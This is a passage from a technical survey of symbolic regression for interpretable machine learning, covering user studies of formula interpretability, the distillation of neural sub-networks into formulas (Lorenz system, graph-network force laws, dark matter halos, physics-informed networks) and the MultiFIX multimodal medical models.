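where l is −1 if the user chose the first formula and 1 if the user chose the second. For example, if the network gives the two formulas scores of 0.2 and 0.5 but the user prefers the first, the loss is 0.3. Reducing it raises the first score relative to the second. NSGA-II then uses ψ as its second objective, alongside the error.

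ML-PIE collects user feedback on the formulas whose network scores are most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by scoring each formula ten times with some of the network's units randomly switched off and comparing how much the scores vary. Before the user's first click, it trains the network on 100 random formulas labeled with the survey score.

Sixty-one engineering students used the system to predict house prices in Boston, credit approvals in Germany, or both. Each run evolved 256 formulas of up to 25 nodes over 50 generations and took about ten minutes. Afterwards, the students compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from searches that used the survey score or formula size. They were not told which formulas came from which search.

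For the simplest formulas, the method made almost no difference. For somewhat more complex ones, the students preferred ML-PIE's formulas to those from the survey score by almost 15% on the housing data and 10% on the credit data. They also preferred ML-PIE's formulas to the size-based ones by 20% on the housing data, but favored the size-based ones by about 7% on the credit data, where simple sums already predicted well.

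Much of this gain may come from preferences that the students shared. Virgolin and colleagues compared how the trained networks ranked about 9,000 formulas, using a distance that is 0 for identical rankings and averages 1 for unrelated ones. The average distance was 0.13 between two students' networks, 0.20 between a student's network and the survey score, and 0.25 between a student's network and size. A few students differed strongly from the rest.

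In the follow-up, *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024) wanted a version that would also work for other kinds of models, such as decision trees. Their network received a count of each operator and variable, a count of the constants, and three numbers describing the shape of the formula's tree, for a total of 24 numbers on the housing data instead of six. In a blind comparison, their 42 students tended to prefer formulas from searches that had not used their feedback.

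The students gave only about 50 answers per run, roughly half as many as in the first study. In tests with simulated users, Nadizar and colleagues found that the network typically could not rank formulas well with so few answers. Asking about the most uncertain formulas worked better than asking about random ones only after 200 to 400 answers. Students who gave many answers tended to prefer the formulas from their own runs, but they may also have been more interested in the task.

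Both studies measured preference rather than understanding. In the first, Virgolin and colleagues did not tell the students what the variables meant or ask them to interpret the formulas, so the students could judge only how the formulas looked.

### The argument for much simpler formulas

Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) argue in *Less is More* that genetic programming should focus on finding accurate formulas within a strict limit on complexity. They point out that several tools in the SRBench benchmark produce formulas averaging more than 100 nodes, which they consider, from their own experience, too large to interpret. The survey score gives this view some support. A formula with 101 nodes and only basic arithmetic scores 34, compared with 76 for one with seven nodes, but the 34 is an extrapolation because the survey's formulas were much smaller.

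Virgolin and colleagues recommend finding such short formulas with methods like their own GP-GOMEA rather than subtree crossover, which tends to replace or stack large blocks of nodes. They also call for better measures of interpretability and more user studies. In their clinical projects, it took several sessions with users to find out what they needed.

The main objection is that an accurate short formula may not exist. Zhou and colleagues argue that every problem requires some minimum complexity to reach a given accuracy. They also cite warnings against assuming that a complex model works well because it has found simple rules.

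Removing most of a formula's variables can reduce its performance far less than simplifying how it uses the rest. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with a formula for loan defaults that multiplied powers of 42 variables, with exponents fitted by gradient descent rather than genetic programming. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare outcomes; random guessing would score about 0.10 here. Cutting the formula to about seven variables reduced the score only from 0.886 to 0.885. Keeping those variables but replacing each exponent with its sign reduced it to 0.642. Turning the formula into a scorecard, which adds points for yes-or-no conditions, reduced it to 0.329.

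### Nested functions, long sums and unfamiliar division

The table gives the survey scores of three formulas that are hard to compare by size alone. The third formula is the analytic quotient, the smooth form of division in GP-GOMEA's operator set.

| Formula | Nodes | Operations | Beyond arithmetic | Directly nested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(sin(sin x)) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 57.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈ | 15 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 72.6 |
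| x₁/√(1 + x₂·x₂) | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 72.1 |

The sum scores highest although it has almost four times as many nodes as the nested sines. This seems right, because a reader can see that raising x₃ by 1 raises the result by 1, whatever the other variables are. Few people could calculate sin(sin(sin 1)) in their heads, but it is easy to see that the nested sines always give a result between −1 and 1, and that the result is positive whenever sin x is positive. A single score for both simulatability and decomposability does not show this difference.

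The analytic quotient's score depends on how the program counts it. If it is treated as a single basic arithmetic operator, it has three nodes and scores 78.0. But a reader who treats it as ordinary division will make serious mistakes. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, ordinary division gives 10 and the analytic quotient gives 0.995. If x₂ is −3 instead, division gives −0.33 and the analytic quotient gives 0.32. The analytic quotient never divides by zero, which helps the search, but people have to learn how it behaves.

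### Correlated inputs

When two inputs move together, a reader can follow every step of a formula and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The survey formula is an example. In formulas with only basic arithmetic, every operation takes two inputs, so the number of operations is always (ℓ − 1)/2. For these formulas, the following version gives exactly the same scores:

score = 79.6 − 0.7·ℓ + 0.5·n_o

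Both versions give the sum of eight variables a score of 72.6. But in the original, more operations seem to make a formula harder to understand, while in this version they seem to make it easier. Scores for plain arithmetic cannot show which version is right, because adding an operation to such a formula always adds nodes too.

The loan formula has a similar problem. In one fitted version, the total interest received has an exponent of +1.92 and the total payment has an exponent of −1.77. On its own, the first exponent suggests that borrowers who have paid a lot of interest are likely to default. But interest is part of the total payment, so the two terms together mostly reflect how large the interest is relative to the total.

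### What the variables mean

Even a formula that is easy to read can be impossible to judge if its variables have no clear meaning. One of Lumadjeng and colleagues' datasets, on credit card fraud, contains anonymized mixtures of the original measurements. An analyst could calculate the fraud score by hand but could not say whether it should rise with the third mixture. The same problem arises with features that a neural network extracts from images.

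Named variables let people compare a formula with other knowledge. In *From Residuals to Reasons*, Rezaei and Krishnan (2026) had language models write corrections to a simple model that predicts how much protein a test-tube reaction will produce. One correction contains the term 0.5·NAD·spermidine, where NAD and spermidine are ingredients in the reaction. A biochemist can look up whether the two are known to reinforce each other, which would be impossible if the term were 0.5·x₁·x₂. Rezaei and Krishnan treat such terms as hypotheses because a good fit does not confirm the mechanism.

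A formula whose variables have meaningful names can still be hard to understand if it combines them strangely. *Developing a novel Comorbidities Index for predicting 10-year mortality in Prostate Cancer (2026)* presents a 31-node formula, evolved with gplearn, and describes it as potentially interpretable by clinicians. Part of the formula divides a tumor grade by smoking burden, divides previous kidney removal by solvent exposure, and adds the results. A doctor would know all four variables, but neither ratio has an obvious medical meaning. The survey score does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on what the variables stand for.

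### Tests with readers in 2026

Lumadjeng and colleagues also tested the loan formula and a fraud formula, both with named variables, on 36 people. They showed each formula alongside three simpler versions: a sentence saying which values should be high or low, a scorecard, and a count of risk conditions. For all four formats, people correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers. The question was easy, since the sign of an exponent gives the answer, and people did not have to calculate a prediction or find a mistake.

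Respondents found all three simpler versions easier than the formula, and few would choose it for practical use. People working in finance or risk chose the formula in 14% of cases and AI researchers in 10%. The finance group mostly preferred the sentence, while the AI researchers mostly preferred the scorecard or the count. None of them saw how well the versions performed, and on the loan data the scorecard and the count were far less accurate than the sentence.

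A much larger experiment tested whether people could predict an algorithm's behavior, but without showing them a formula. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people political posts in the order chosen by one of 25 algorithms, then asked them to predict which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants did well when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it as they would. If any of these conditions failed, their predictions were close to random, even for algorithms that simply counted words. Some algorithms based on large language models were easy to predict. If this also holds for formulas, a short formula that matches no familiar concept could be harder to predict than a large model that matches one.

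Neither experiment measured whether reading an evolved formula helps people predict a model's output or correct its errors. Such a test would need to compare people who see the formula with people who do not. Even correct predictions would not prove full understanding, because people can learn to predict a model without fully grasping its rule, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter? (2026)*. Using language models in place of human readers would be cheaper, but according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability (2026)*, they can bypass the explanation being tested.

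## Replacing a trained sub-network step by step

To replace one part of a trained network, engineers record the part's inputs and outputs, fit formulas to them, swap the formulas in, and then retrain the rest of the network. How well this works depends largely on the network's design, because a part that does one job with a few numbers is much easier to replace than one that contributes to several jobs.

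### The procedure on a chaotic system

Tan and colleagues go through all these steps with SymTorch on the Lorenz system. Its three variables change at the rates

ẋ = 10(y − x),  ẏ = x(28 − z) − y,  ż = xy − 2.7z

They simulated one path of 160,000 time steps, trained on the first half, and tested on the second. In real experiments, a sensor often picks up a mixture of the underlying variables. To imitate this, they converted the three variables into ten measurements, each a random weighted sum of the three. The network receives the ten measurements and predicts how fast each one is changing.

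The network has three stages. An encoder reduces the ten measurements to three numbers using weighted sums. A middle part, with two layers of 64 units, predicts how fast these three numbers change. A decoder then reverses the encoder, turning three numbers back into ten. The middle part is a good target for replacement because it has 4,611 weights and offsets but only three inputs and three outputs. It must also contain all of the system's nonlinear behavior, since the encoder and decoder can compute only weighted sums.

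Once SymTorch has recorded the middle part's inputs and outputs, PySR searches for one formula per output, here with addition, subtraction and multiplication and a maximum complexity of 35. This took five to ten minutes on an Apple M4 Max processor. For each output, the user picks a formula from the Pareto front or accepts the one with the best score. The formula for the first output was

(−0.14x₂ + 11.59)(x₂ − x₀) + (0.82x₁ + 4.16)(0.50x₂ + 0.61x₀ + x₁ + 7.09) − 34.48

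One SymTorch command then replaces the sub-network with the formulas. The sub-network no longer runs, which saves computing time, and another command restores it. Training can continue after the swap because the program can still calculate how the error depends on the weights in the layers before the formulas. Tan and colleagues kept the formulas fixed and retrained the encoder for 200 passes through the data, because it had adapted to the original sub-network and was not ideal for the formulas.

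The table gives the mean squared errors on the two halves of the path.

| Version | Training half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.22 | 8.18 |
| With formulas | 15.52 | 15.65 |
| With formulas, after retraining | 12.51 | 12.66 |

All three versions explain more than 99.8% of the variation. The formulas almost doubled the error, and retraining removed about 40% of the increase. Yet both versions with formulas beat the original network on the 200 new paths. This advantage did not show up in the test half because that half continues the path used for training.

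Besides learning peculiarities of its training path, the network may have had trouble with new paths that started in regions the training path never visited. Cranmer and colleagues note that outside the training data, the outputs of networks built from the most common type of unit follow straight lines, while the products in the formulas keep curving, as the true equations do.

The formulas do not look like the Lorenz equations, partly because x₀, x₁ and x₂ are mixtures of the original variables. But two of the three formulas also contain products of three variables, such as −0.01·x₁·x₂². The Lorenz equations contain products of at most two variables, and no linear change of coordinates can alter that, so these terms must be errors. They are small, but they could mislead someone trying to learn the physics from the formulas.

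### Why separate fits are easier

Many systems have a law of the form z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + …), where an inner function g applies to each object and an outer function f applies to the sum. If there are N candidate formulas for each function, searching for both at once involves N² possible pairs, while searching for each separately involves only 2N candidates.

Cranmer and colleagues give an example with 100 time steps, where g is e^(x₃) + cos(2x₁) and f squares the sum. With a billion candidates for each function, a joint search covers 10¹⁸ pairs, while searching for each function separately covers only two billion candidates. At a million tests per second, the joint search would take about 32,000 years and the separate searches 33 minutes. Genetic programming does not try every candidate, so the actual time saved is different. In a joint search, a correct g also cannot be identified while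 f is still wrong.

Separate searches need the outputs of g, which the data do not contain. A trained network can supply them if one of its parts computes g and another computes f. Cranmer and colleagues tested Eureqa without a network by running it directly on simulations of six particles that attract each other. Its formula for the acceleration of particle 2 fitted poorly and did not even include that particle's own position.

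### Force laws from a graph network

Graph networks already divide the work in this way. In Cranmer and colleagues' experiments, each node is a particle with a position, a velocity, a charge and a mass. The network uses two learned functions:

eᵢⱼ = φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ)

aᵢ = φᵛ(vᵢ, Σⱼ eᵢⱼ)

The message function φᵉ takes the features v of two particles and returns a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach particle i. The node function φᵛ then uses this sum and the particle's own features to predict the particle's acceleration. In Newtonian mechanics, the forces on an object likewise add up, and their total determines its acceleration. But the network is trained only on accelerations, without force labels for the messages.

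Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles under several force laws, in two and three dimensions, and trained four versions of the network. The standard version had messages with 100 components, and the bottleneck version had one component per spatial dimension. The other two kept 100 components but added a penalty to the training error. The L1 penalty is proportional to the average absolute size of the components, so training pushes unnecessary ones toward zero. The KL penalty treats each component as a random draw and grows as its distribution moves away from a standard bell curve, so unnecessary components turn into noise.

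They then tested how well a weighted sum of the true force components matched the largest message components, and whether PySR could recover the force law. The table covers four laws, each in two and three dimensions.

| Version | R² between messages and forces | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 penalty | 0.98 to 1.00, but below 0.01 for charges | 6 of 8 |
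| KL penalty | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 of 8 |

Prediction errors do not reveal this difference. On springs in two dimensions, the standard network had an error of 0.047 and the L1 version 0.045, but the R² between messages and forces was 0.03 for the standard network and 1.00 for the L1 version. The standard network spreads the force over many components in a way that no short formula captures.

For a force that falls with the square of the distance, the bottleneck version in three dimensions gave

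(0.021·Δx·m₂ − 0.077·Δy·m₂) / r³

where Δx and Δy are the differences in position, r is the distance and m₂ is the mass of the other particle. The power is 3 because the strength of the force contributes 1/r² and its direction contributes Δx/r or Δy/r. Eureqa also recovered a force that switches on only beyond a distance of 2, with an if-then-else operator. With the standard version, it produced formulas such as (0.041 + m₂·c)/r, where c jumps from 0.067 to 0.021 when Δz becomes positive. That formula is short and readable, but it is not the law behind the simulation.

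A variant of the network predicts energy instead of acceleration. Each pair of particles then contributes a single number, so no penalty is needed. For charged particles, the search found an interaction energy with the correct form, 0.0019·q₁q₂/r, plus terms that do not affect the motion.

### Why the messages are mixtures of the forces

The recovered formula above combines Δx and Δy because training determines the messages only up to a linear transformation. Suppose the network predicts the net force on a particle perfectly for any number of neighbors. With one neighbor, the node function must turn a single message into a single force. With several, it must turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces. Therefore

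φᵛ(e₁ + e₂) = φᵛ(e₁) + φᵛ(e₂)

so φᵛ is linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as the force, φᵛ can be inverted, and each message is a linear transformation of the true force.

For example, the network could send the messages 2Fₓ + F_y and Fₓ − F_y instead of Fₓ and F_y. If their sums over all neighbors are E₁ and E₂, the node function can recover the components of the net force as (E₁ + E₂)/3 and (E₁ − 2E₂)/3. The predictions are identical, so both versions fit the data equally well. When messages have 100 components, φᵛ has no unique inverse, and the argument no longer determines the form of a single message.

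The transformation may also depend on the receiving particle, which explains why that particle's mass, m₁, is missing from the formula although gravity is proportional to m₁·m₂. Tan and colleagues point out that the message function can learn accelerations instead of forces. Dividing the force by m₁ leaves m₂/r², and the node function then only has to pass on the sum. Someone who knew nothing about gravity could wrongly conclude from the message formula that the force does not depend on the receiver's mass.

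The bottleneck works best but requires the user to know how many components the force has. Tan and colleagues' 2026 variant starts with 100 components and removes some during training. It runs about 10,000 sample points through the message function, finds the components that vary least, and sets them to zero. It stops removing components 65% of the way through training.

Tan and colleagues tested the pruned network on four force laws in two dimensions, with two message components for each law. PySR found the correct form for all eight components with pruning and with the bottleneck, six with the L1 penalty, and four each with the KL penalty and the standard network. This count is generous because it includes formulas with a small extra constant or one direction missing. The pruned network's prediction errors were also close to the bottleneck's. They say pruning does not require knowing the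 number of dimensions, but they describe pruning until the message size matches that number, and they give no rule for recognizing that point in an unknown system.

One of the pruned network's fronts shows how the choice of size works in practice. The force falls with the square of the distance, and the four most complex formulas had these losses:

| Complexity | Loss | Terms in the numerator |
|---|---|---|
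| 14 | 0.0513 | m₂·Δx |
| 16 | 0.0260 | m₂·(Δx + Δy) |
| 18 | 0.0128 | m₂·(Δx + 0.59·Δy) |
| 20 | 0.0125 | (m₂ + 0.06)·(Δx + 0.59·Δy) |

All four formulas divide by r³. The last real improvement comes at complexity 18, where the formula gets separate weights for the two directions, and PySR selects this formula based on its score. The next formula only adds a small constant to the mass, and its loss is almost the same.

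### A new formula for dark matter

The correct formulas in these tests were known in advance, but Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem without a known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser a halo's surroundings are than average, a quantity called overdensity. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, and the network connected halos within 50 distance units of each other.

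With the L1 penalty, only one of the 100 message components carried information. Its standard deviation was about 10⁻², while those of the other 99 were below 10⁻⁸. The search therefore had to find just one formula for the messages and one for the node function. Together they gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃·Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆·rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where δ is the overdensity, M is a halo's mass, r is the distance between two halos, and the C's are constants. Cranmer and colleagues refitted all the constants to the original data, because the network had only approximated the data and the formulas had only approximated the network.

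The average error was 0.0882. A hand-designed formula that sums the mass within 20 distance units had an error of 0.121, and always predicting the same value gave 0.421. A similar formula that uses the halos' speeds instead of their masses reached 0.120 and could be useful because astronomers can observe speeds more directly than masses.

The new formula is more like the hand-made one than it looks. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbor's weight hardly changes up to a certain distance and then drops almost to zero. In effect, the formula adds up the mass within a fixed radius, as the hand-made one does. The main differences are that its radius is fitted to the data, it adds a constant for each neighbor, and it divides by a term that grows with the halo's own mass. It also has seven fitted constants, compared with three in the hand-made formula, so some of the improvement may come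 from its greater flexibility.

To compare the formula with the network, Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest fifth of the halos, those with an overdensity above 1, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search found a formula of the same form. The network had a lower error than the formula on the training halos, 0.0634 compared with 0.0811. On the excluded dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's was 0.0892. The formula for the Lorenz system was also less accurate than the network on familiar data but more accurate on new data.

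### Solutions of equations from ten data points

An expression can also replace the whole network. Tan and colleagues did this with physics-informed neural networks, whose training error includes a penalty for violating a known differential equation. They used three systems: heat spreading along a rod, a wave, and an oscillator that gradually comes to rest. Each network had only ten data points, all free of noise. Ordinary networks trained on the same points made much worse predictions.

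Ten points are also very few for a search over formulas. A trained network can produce as many more as needed, so Tan and colleagues ran 5,000 random inputs through each network and gave the results to PySR. The table compares the formulas PySR found with the exact solutions.

| System | Exact solution | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | e^(−1.974t)·sin(3.142x) | e^(−1.981t)·sin(3.144x) |
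| Wave | sin(3.142x)·cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x)·cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator | 1.005·e^(−2t)·cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t)·cos(19.625t) |

The heat and wave formulas are almost exact. They also yield physical constants that Tan and colleagues had not given to the networks. The heat formula implies a diffusivity of 0.201, closer to the true value of 0.200 than the network's estimate of 0.196. For the oscillator, the search missed the shift of 0.10 inside the cosine, but the formula's slightly low frequency partly compensates for this over the time range of the data.

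These experiments recover the solutions of known equations, which is easier than discovering the equations. The oscillator network also had the correct constants from the start. Tan and colleagues argue that the network's extra data guide the search toward physically consistent formulas, but they do not report what PySR finds from the ten points alone.

### Formulas for every layer

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, describe SRNet, which fits formulas to all the layers of a network at once. Instead of a separate formula for each output, it uses a single formula f for the whole layer and gives each output its own weight and offset:

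hᵢ = wᵢ·fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + bᵢ

Here hᵢ is the list of outputs of layer i, and wᵢ and bᵢ are lists of the same length. Cartesian genetic programming searches for the formulas, and a numerical optimizer finds the weights wᵢ and offsets bᵢ. SRNet adds the average error over the hidden layers to the error of the final output, so a candidate has to match the hidden layers' outputs as well as the final one. To build the next parent, SRNet takes the best formula for the first layer from the whole population, then the best formula for the second layer given that choice, and so on.

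This keeps the number of formulas small but is very restrictive. All the outputs of a layer depend on the single number that f returns, so the later layers receive only the information in that number. A real layer with 100 outputs can pass on much more.

Luo and colleagues tested SRNet on networks trained on 12 known equations and five classification datasets. In many cases the formula for each layer was short, but the combined formula was not. For a network trained on sin x + sin(x + x²), it was

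0.29 − 4.01·sin(sin(2.36·cos(0.41·sin(0.26x + sin(sin x) − 0.068) + 0.49) − 2.03))

This matches the network closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0006, but it is much harder to read than the original equation. For one network with three hidden layers, the combined formula was too long for the paper's main text. The formula for a network trained on 2·sin x·cos y was short, −0.01y + 1.69·sin x + 0.0021, but it omitted the cosine.

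For classification, Luo and colleagues sampled 1,000 points near the boundary where the network's predicted class changes. On four of the five datasets, SRNet's predictions matched the network's on all the test points. On the fifth, which describes mushrooms using 22 features, they matched on only 76%, compared with 94% and 98% for two methods that fit separate small models near individual cases. Luo and colleagues attribute the lower match to the sampling, because 1,000 points are very sparse in 22 dimensions.

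A formula can closely match a network without being meaningful. On census data, SRNet reduced a network that predicts income to a function of three features, based on capital gains plus a code for race minus a code for family relationship. The codes are arbitrary numbers assigned to categories, so the result of this arithmetic has no clear meaning.

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Network with Symbolic Regression*, also use Cartesian genetic programming, but they replace only one selected module and then retrain the others. They aim to make networks smaller. They tested the method on fully connected networks and convolutional ones, which are common in image recognition. They compared it with pruning, which here means deleting parts of a network, and with training a smaller network to imitate the original. They report that their method reduces the number of parameters while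 maintaining or improving accuracy.

### Too many inputs

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of inputs. A nine-node formula with only two-input operators has five leaves, each holding a variable or a constant placeholder. Going from three variables to 30 multiplies the number of such formulas by about 28,000.

The main remedy is to reduce the number of inputs before the search starts. A bottleneck does this during training. Users can also combine variables by hand, as Tan and colleagues did when they replaced the particles' coordinates with Δx, Δy and r. This makes the search easier but assumes that only relative positions matter. For the much wider layers of language models, Tan and colleagues compress the inputs statistically. If a part is still too complicated for one formula, SymTorch can fit a simple formula that holds only near a chosen input.

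### Functions spread over several parts

A network may split one function among several parts, so that each computes a fragment that means little on its own. Such a fragment may have no simple formula, in which case a longer search will not help. Tan and colleagues recommend restricting the design so that each part can learn only one function. In the Lorenz network, for example, the encoder is linear, so it cannot learn any of the nonlinear dynamics. The missing mass m₁ shows that some freedom can remain even in a well-designed network.

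Restricting a network requires knowing something about the problem. Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026), in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, use an automated search to choose how many rounds of messages the graph network passes and whether it adds the messages up, averages them, or keeps only the largest or smallest. The choice is informative, since keeping the largest value suggests that extreme local conditions matter more than typical ones. The search is still limited to a fixed set of building blocks.

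When scientists already know part of the law, they can write that part as ordinary equations and leave only the remainder to the network. Balamurali, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-UDE*, do this for the current through a very small transistor:

current = W · Q · (μ₀ + U) · E

W is the width of the channel, Q is the charge in it, and E is the effective electric field. The term μ₀ is the standard estimate of how easily the charge moves, and U is a small network that corrects it. The constants in the known equations were tuned before the network was switched on, so that it would not learn physics that the equations already describe. The correction reduced the average relative error from 70.33% to 11.01%. Replacing the network with one evolved formula raised the error by less than 1.4 percentage points. The measurements came from a detailed simulator rather than real transistors.

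### Errors that build up

If one formula feeds another, the second receives slightly wrong inputs and adds its own error. Suppose a message formula is always 5% too low. Once both formulas are in place, a node formula fitted to the original network's messages will receive sums that are 5% too low, while one fitted to the sums that the message formula produces can correct for the error. Chen, An and colleagues (2026) set up their second search the second way in *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data*, and SRNet does the same from layer to layer.

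Refitting all the constants at the end, as Cranmer and colleagues did, can correct errors in a formula's constants but not in its form. Retraining the remaining neural parts can also compensate for some errors in form, but it may hide them, because task accuracy recovers while the formula stays wrong.

Yao and colleagues combine joint refitting with a linear correction to each formula. Their method selects terms with sparse regression instead of genetic programming, but the problem is the same. The corrections can make the model very long. When they predicted how strongly molecules stick to metal surfaces, their most accurate version had 1,912 terms and an error of 0.23 electronvolts. A penalty on the corrections reduced it to 801 terms but raised the error to 0.27. Neither version is readable, so they then remove terms until only a compact formula remains.

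Correcting more parts does not always improve accuracy. On a dataset about how molecules dissolve in water, Yao and colleagues got an error of 1.16 kilocalories per mole when they corrected only the part with the worst formula, and 1.40 when they corrected every part.

### Inputs outside the recorded range

The search compares a formula with the original part only on the recorded inputs. On other inputs the two may differ greatly, especially if the formula contains a division or an exponential. Recording a wider range helps only where the network is reliable, since the formula would otherwise reproduce the network's errors. The oscillator network had data only up to a time of 0.361, but its training enforced the differential equation up to a time of 1, so it was reasonable to record outputs over the whole range.

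A better test is to hold back an extreme part of the data, as Cranmer and colleagues did with the dense halos. Known physics can also limit the formula's errors. In Balamurali and colleagues' transistor model, the factor E makes the current zero when there is no voltage along the channel, whatever the evolved formula returns. They also ran the finished model in a circuit simulator, at steady voltages and with rapid switching, and it remained stable.

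Retraining after the swap can create this problem. When the layers before a formula change, its inputs change too and may leave the range on which the search fitted it. Engineers can check for this by recording the inputs again after retraining. If the range has shifted, they have to refit the formula's constants to the task itself, because the original sub-network never worked with the retrained layers and is no longer a good guide.

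## Replacing the tabular and fusion parts of a medical image model

Formulas are a poor match for photographs, because a color image of 200 × 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers and no single one means much. But doctors often combine an image with a few facts that suit a formula well, such as a patient's age and sex. *MultiFIX* (Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a network on both kinds of data and uses formulas to replace only the parts that do not process the image.

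### Three networks and a bottleneck

MultiFIX consists of three networks. The image network reduces each picture to one or a few numbers, the image features I. The tabular network does the same with the patient's other data and produces the tabular features T. The fusion network receives only these features:

prediction = F(I, T)

This bottleneck makes the replacement practical, because the fusion formula usually needs at most three inputs from each kind of data.

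In the basic version, the three networks are trained together, end to end, and the only labels are the final answers, so nobody specifies what I and T should represent. After training, GP-GOMEA evolves one formula for each tabular feature and another for the fusion network. The operators include arithmetic, comparisons, AND, OR and if-then-else, and the formulas' expression trees have a height of at most four. Malafaia and colleagues run each search five times and keep the most accurate formula. The formulas then replace the tabular and fusion networks, while the image network stays neural.

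To explain the image network, they use Grad-CAM, a method that produces heat maps. A layer of an image network contains many grids of numbers, and each grid Aₖ records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly a feature depends on each grid, averages this over all positions to get a weight wₖ, and combines the grids:

heat map = max(0, Σ wₖ·Aₖ)

The bright areas are the parts of the picture that raised the feature's value.

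### A worked example with four classes

The first test used 200 artificial cases. Each had a picture of a star or a square and 20 numbers, which were related to a hidden yes-or-no property A. The correct class was 2·square + A, where "square" is 1 for a square and 0 for a star. After training and replacement, the model was

T = 1 if x₅·x₁₀ + x₁₆³ > x₂, and otherwise 0

class = 3 − T − 2I

The fusion formula works even though it subtracts both features where the true rule adds them, because both features are inverted, as the truth table shows. When I is 1, the formula can give only 0 or 1, the two classes with a star, so I = 1 means a star, not a square. When T is 1, the formula can give only 0 or 2, the two classes in which A is 0, so T = 1 means that A is absent.

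| Square | A | Correct class | I | T | 3 − T − 2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both features are therefore inverted, although Malafaia and colleagues mention only the image feature. Substituting I = 1 − square and T = 1 − A into the formula recovers 2·square + A. Training rewards only the correct class, so the network can learn either a feature or its opposite. The graph networks that learned force laws had a similar freedom. The inversion does not affect the predictions, but a reader who assumes that T = 1 means "A is present" would interpret the model backward.

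Balanced accuracy was 0.995 before the replacement and 1.000 after. With 200 cases in four classes of similar size, one mistake lowers the score by about 0.005, so the formulas corrected roughly one case. This was the easiest version of the data. When Malafaia and colleagues shrank the pictures to 10 × 10 pixels, even an image network trained directly to tell stars from squares scored 0.515.

### When neither input helps by itself

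A harder test used XOR, which gives "yes" if exactly one of two properties is present. The first property was that the picture showed a circle instead of a rectangle, and the second was that x₀ + x₁ + x₂ was greater than 1.5. Knowing only one property does not help predict the answer, because the answer is "yes" about half the time whether or not that property is present.

End-to-end training failed, with a balanced accuracy of 0.495. The tabular network gave nearly the same output for every case, and the image network overfitted to the training images.

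A simplified calculation shows why this problem is hard for backpropagation, the standard method of training networks by following the slope of the error. If each feature is coded as −1 or 1, XOR is the product −I·T. Its slope with respect to I is −T, so the direction in which training should change the image feature depends on T. As long as T is unrelated to the true property, the updates from different cases cancel out. The tabular feature depends on I in the same way, so each network can make progress only after the other has.

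Malafaia and colleagues solved this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. They used its compressing half, the encoder, as the start of the image network.

| Image network | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 0.495 |
| Pretrained encoder, trained along with the rest | 0.652 |
| Pretrained encoder, frozen throughout | 0.778 |
| Pretrained encoder, frozen at first and then trained | 0.965 |

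Freezing the encoder for the first part of training forces the tabular network to start learning. Some of the last improvement may have come from other settings tuned at the same time. Little room for improvement remained, because networks trained directly on the two hidden properties scored 0.982 and 0.975, and combining them would give about 0.96 if their errors were independent.

Accuracy fell with the formulas in place, even though the fusion formula computed XOR correctly. Malafaia and colleagues attribute the loss to how they converted the features to yes-or-no values. The networks pass on numbers such as 0.45, which a fusion network can learn to treat as a "yes", but with the formulas, every feature below 0.5 counted as a "no". XOR is especially sensitive to such errors because changing either feature always changes the answer, whereas with AND, changing one feature matters only if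 the other is a "yes".

The tabular formula, 2x₂ + x₁ > 1.1, was probably a bigger problem than the 0.5 threshold because it leaves out x₀, and adjusting the threshold would not fix that. If the three variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula agrees with the true rule in only about 73% of cases, and no rule without x₀ can agree in more than about 79%.

Malafaia and colleagues also tried an XOR of three properties: a circle, a triangle and the same tabular rule. Training failed even with a pretrained and temporarily frozen encoder. In the simplified calculation, the slope for each feature is now the product of the other two, so a network gets a useful signal only if both of those features are already partly right.

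### Six ways to train the networks

Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues (2025), in *A Step towards Interpretable Multimodal AI Models with MultiFIX*, compared six training strategies. They generated 1,000 pictures, in which a circle, a rectangle and a triangle each appeared with a probability of 50%, and gave random colors to a quarter of the pixels. Each picture came with ten random numbers between 0 and 1. The paper mentions five problems but reports results for four:

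- **AND:** the picture has a circle and x₁ > x₂.
- **XOR:** exactly one of these two conditions is true.
- **Multiclass:** the class is 2·circle + (x₁ > x₂).
- **Multifeature:** the picture has a circle and x₁ > x₂, or it has no triangle and x₃ > x₄.

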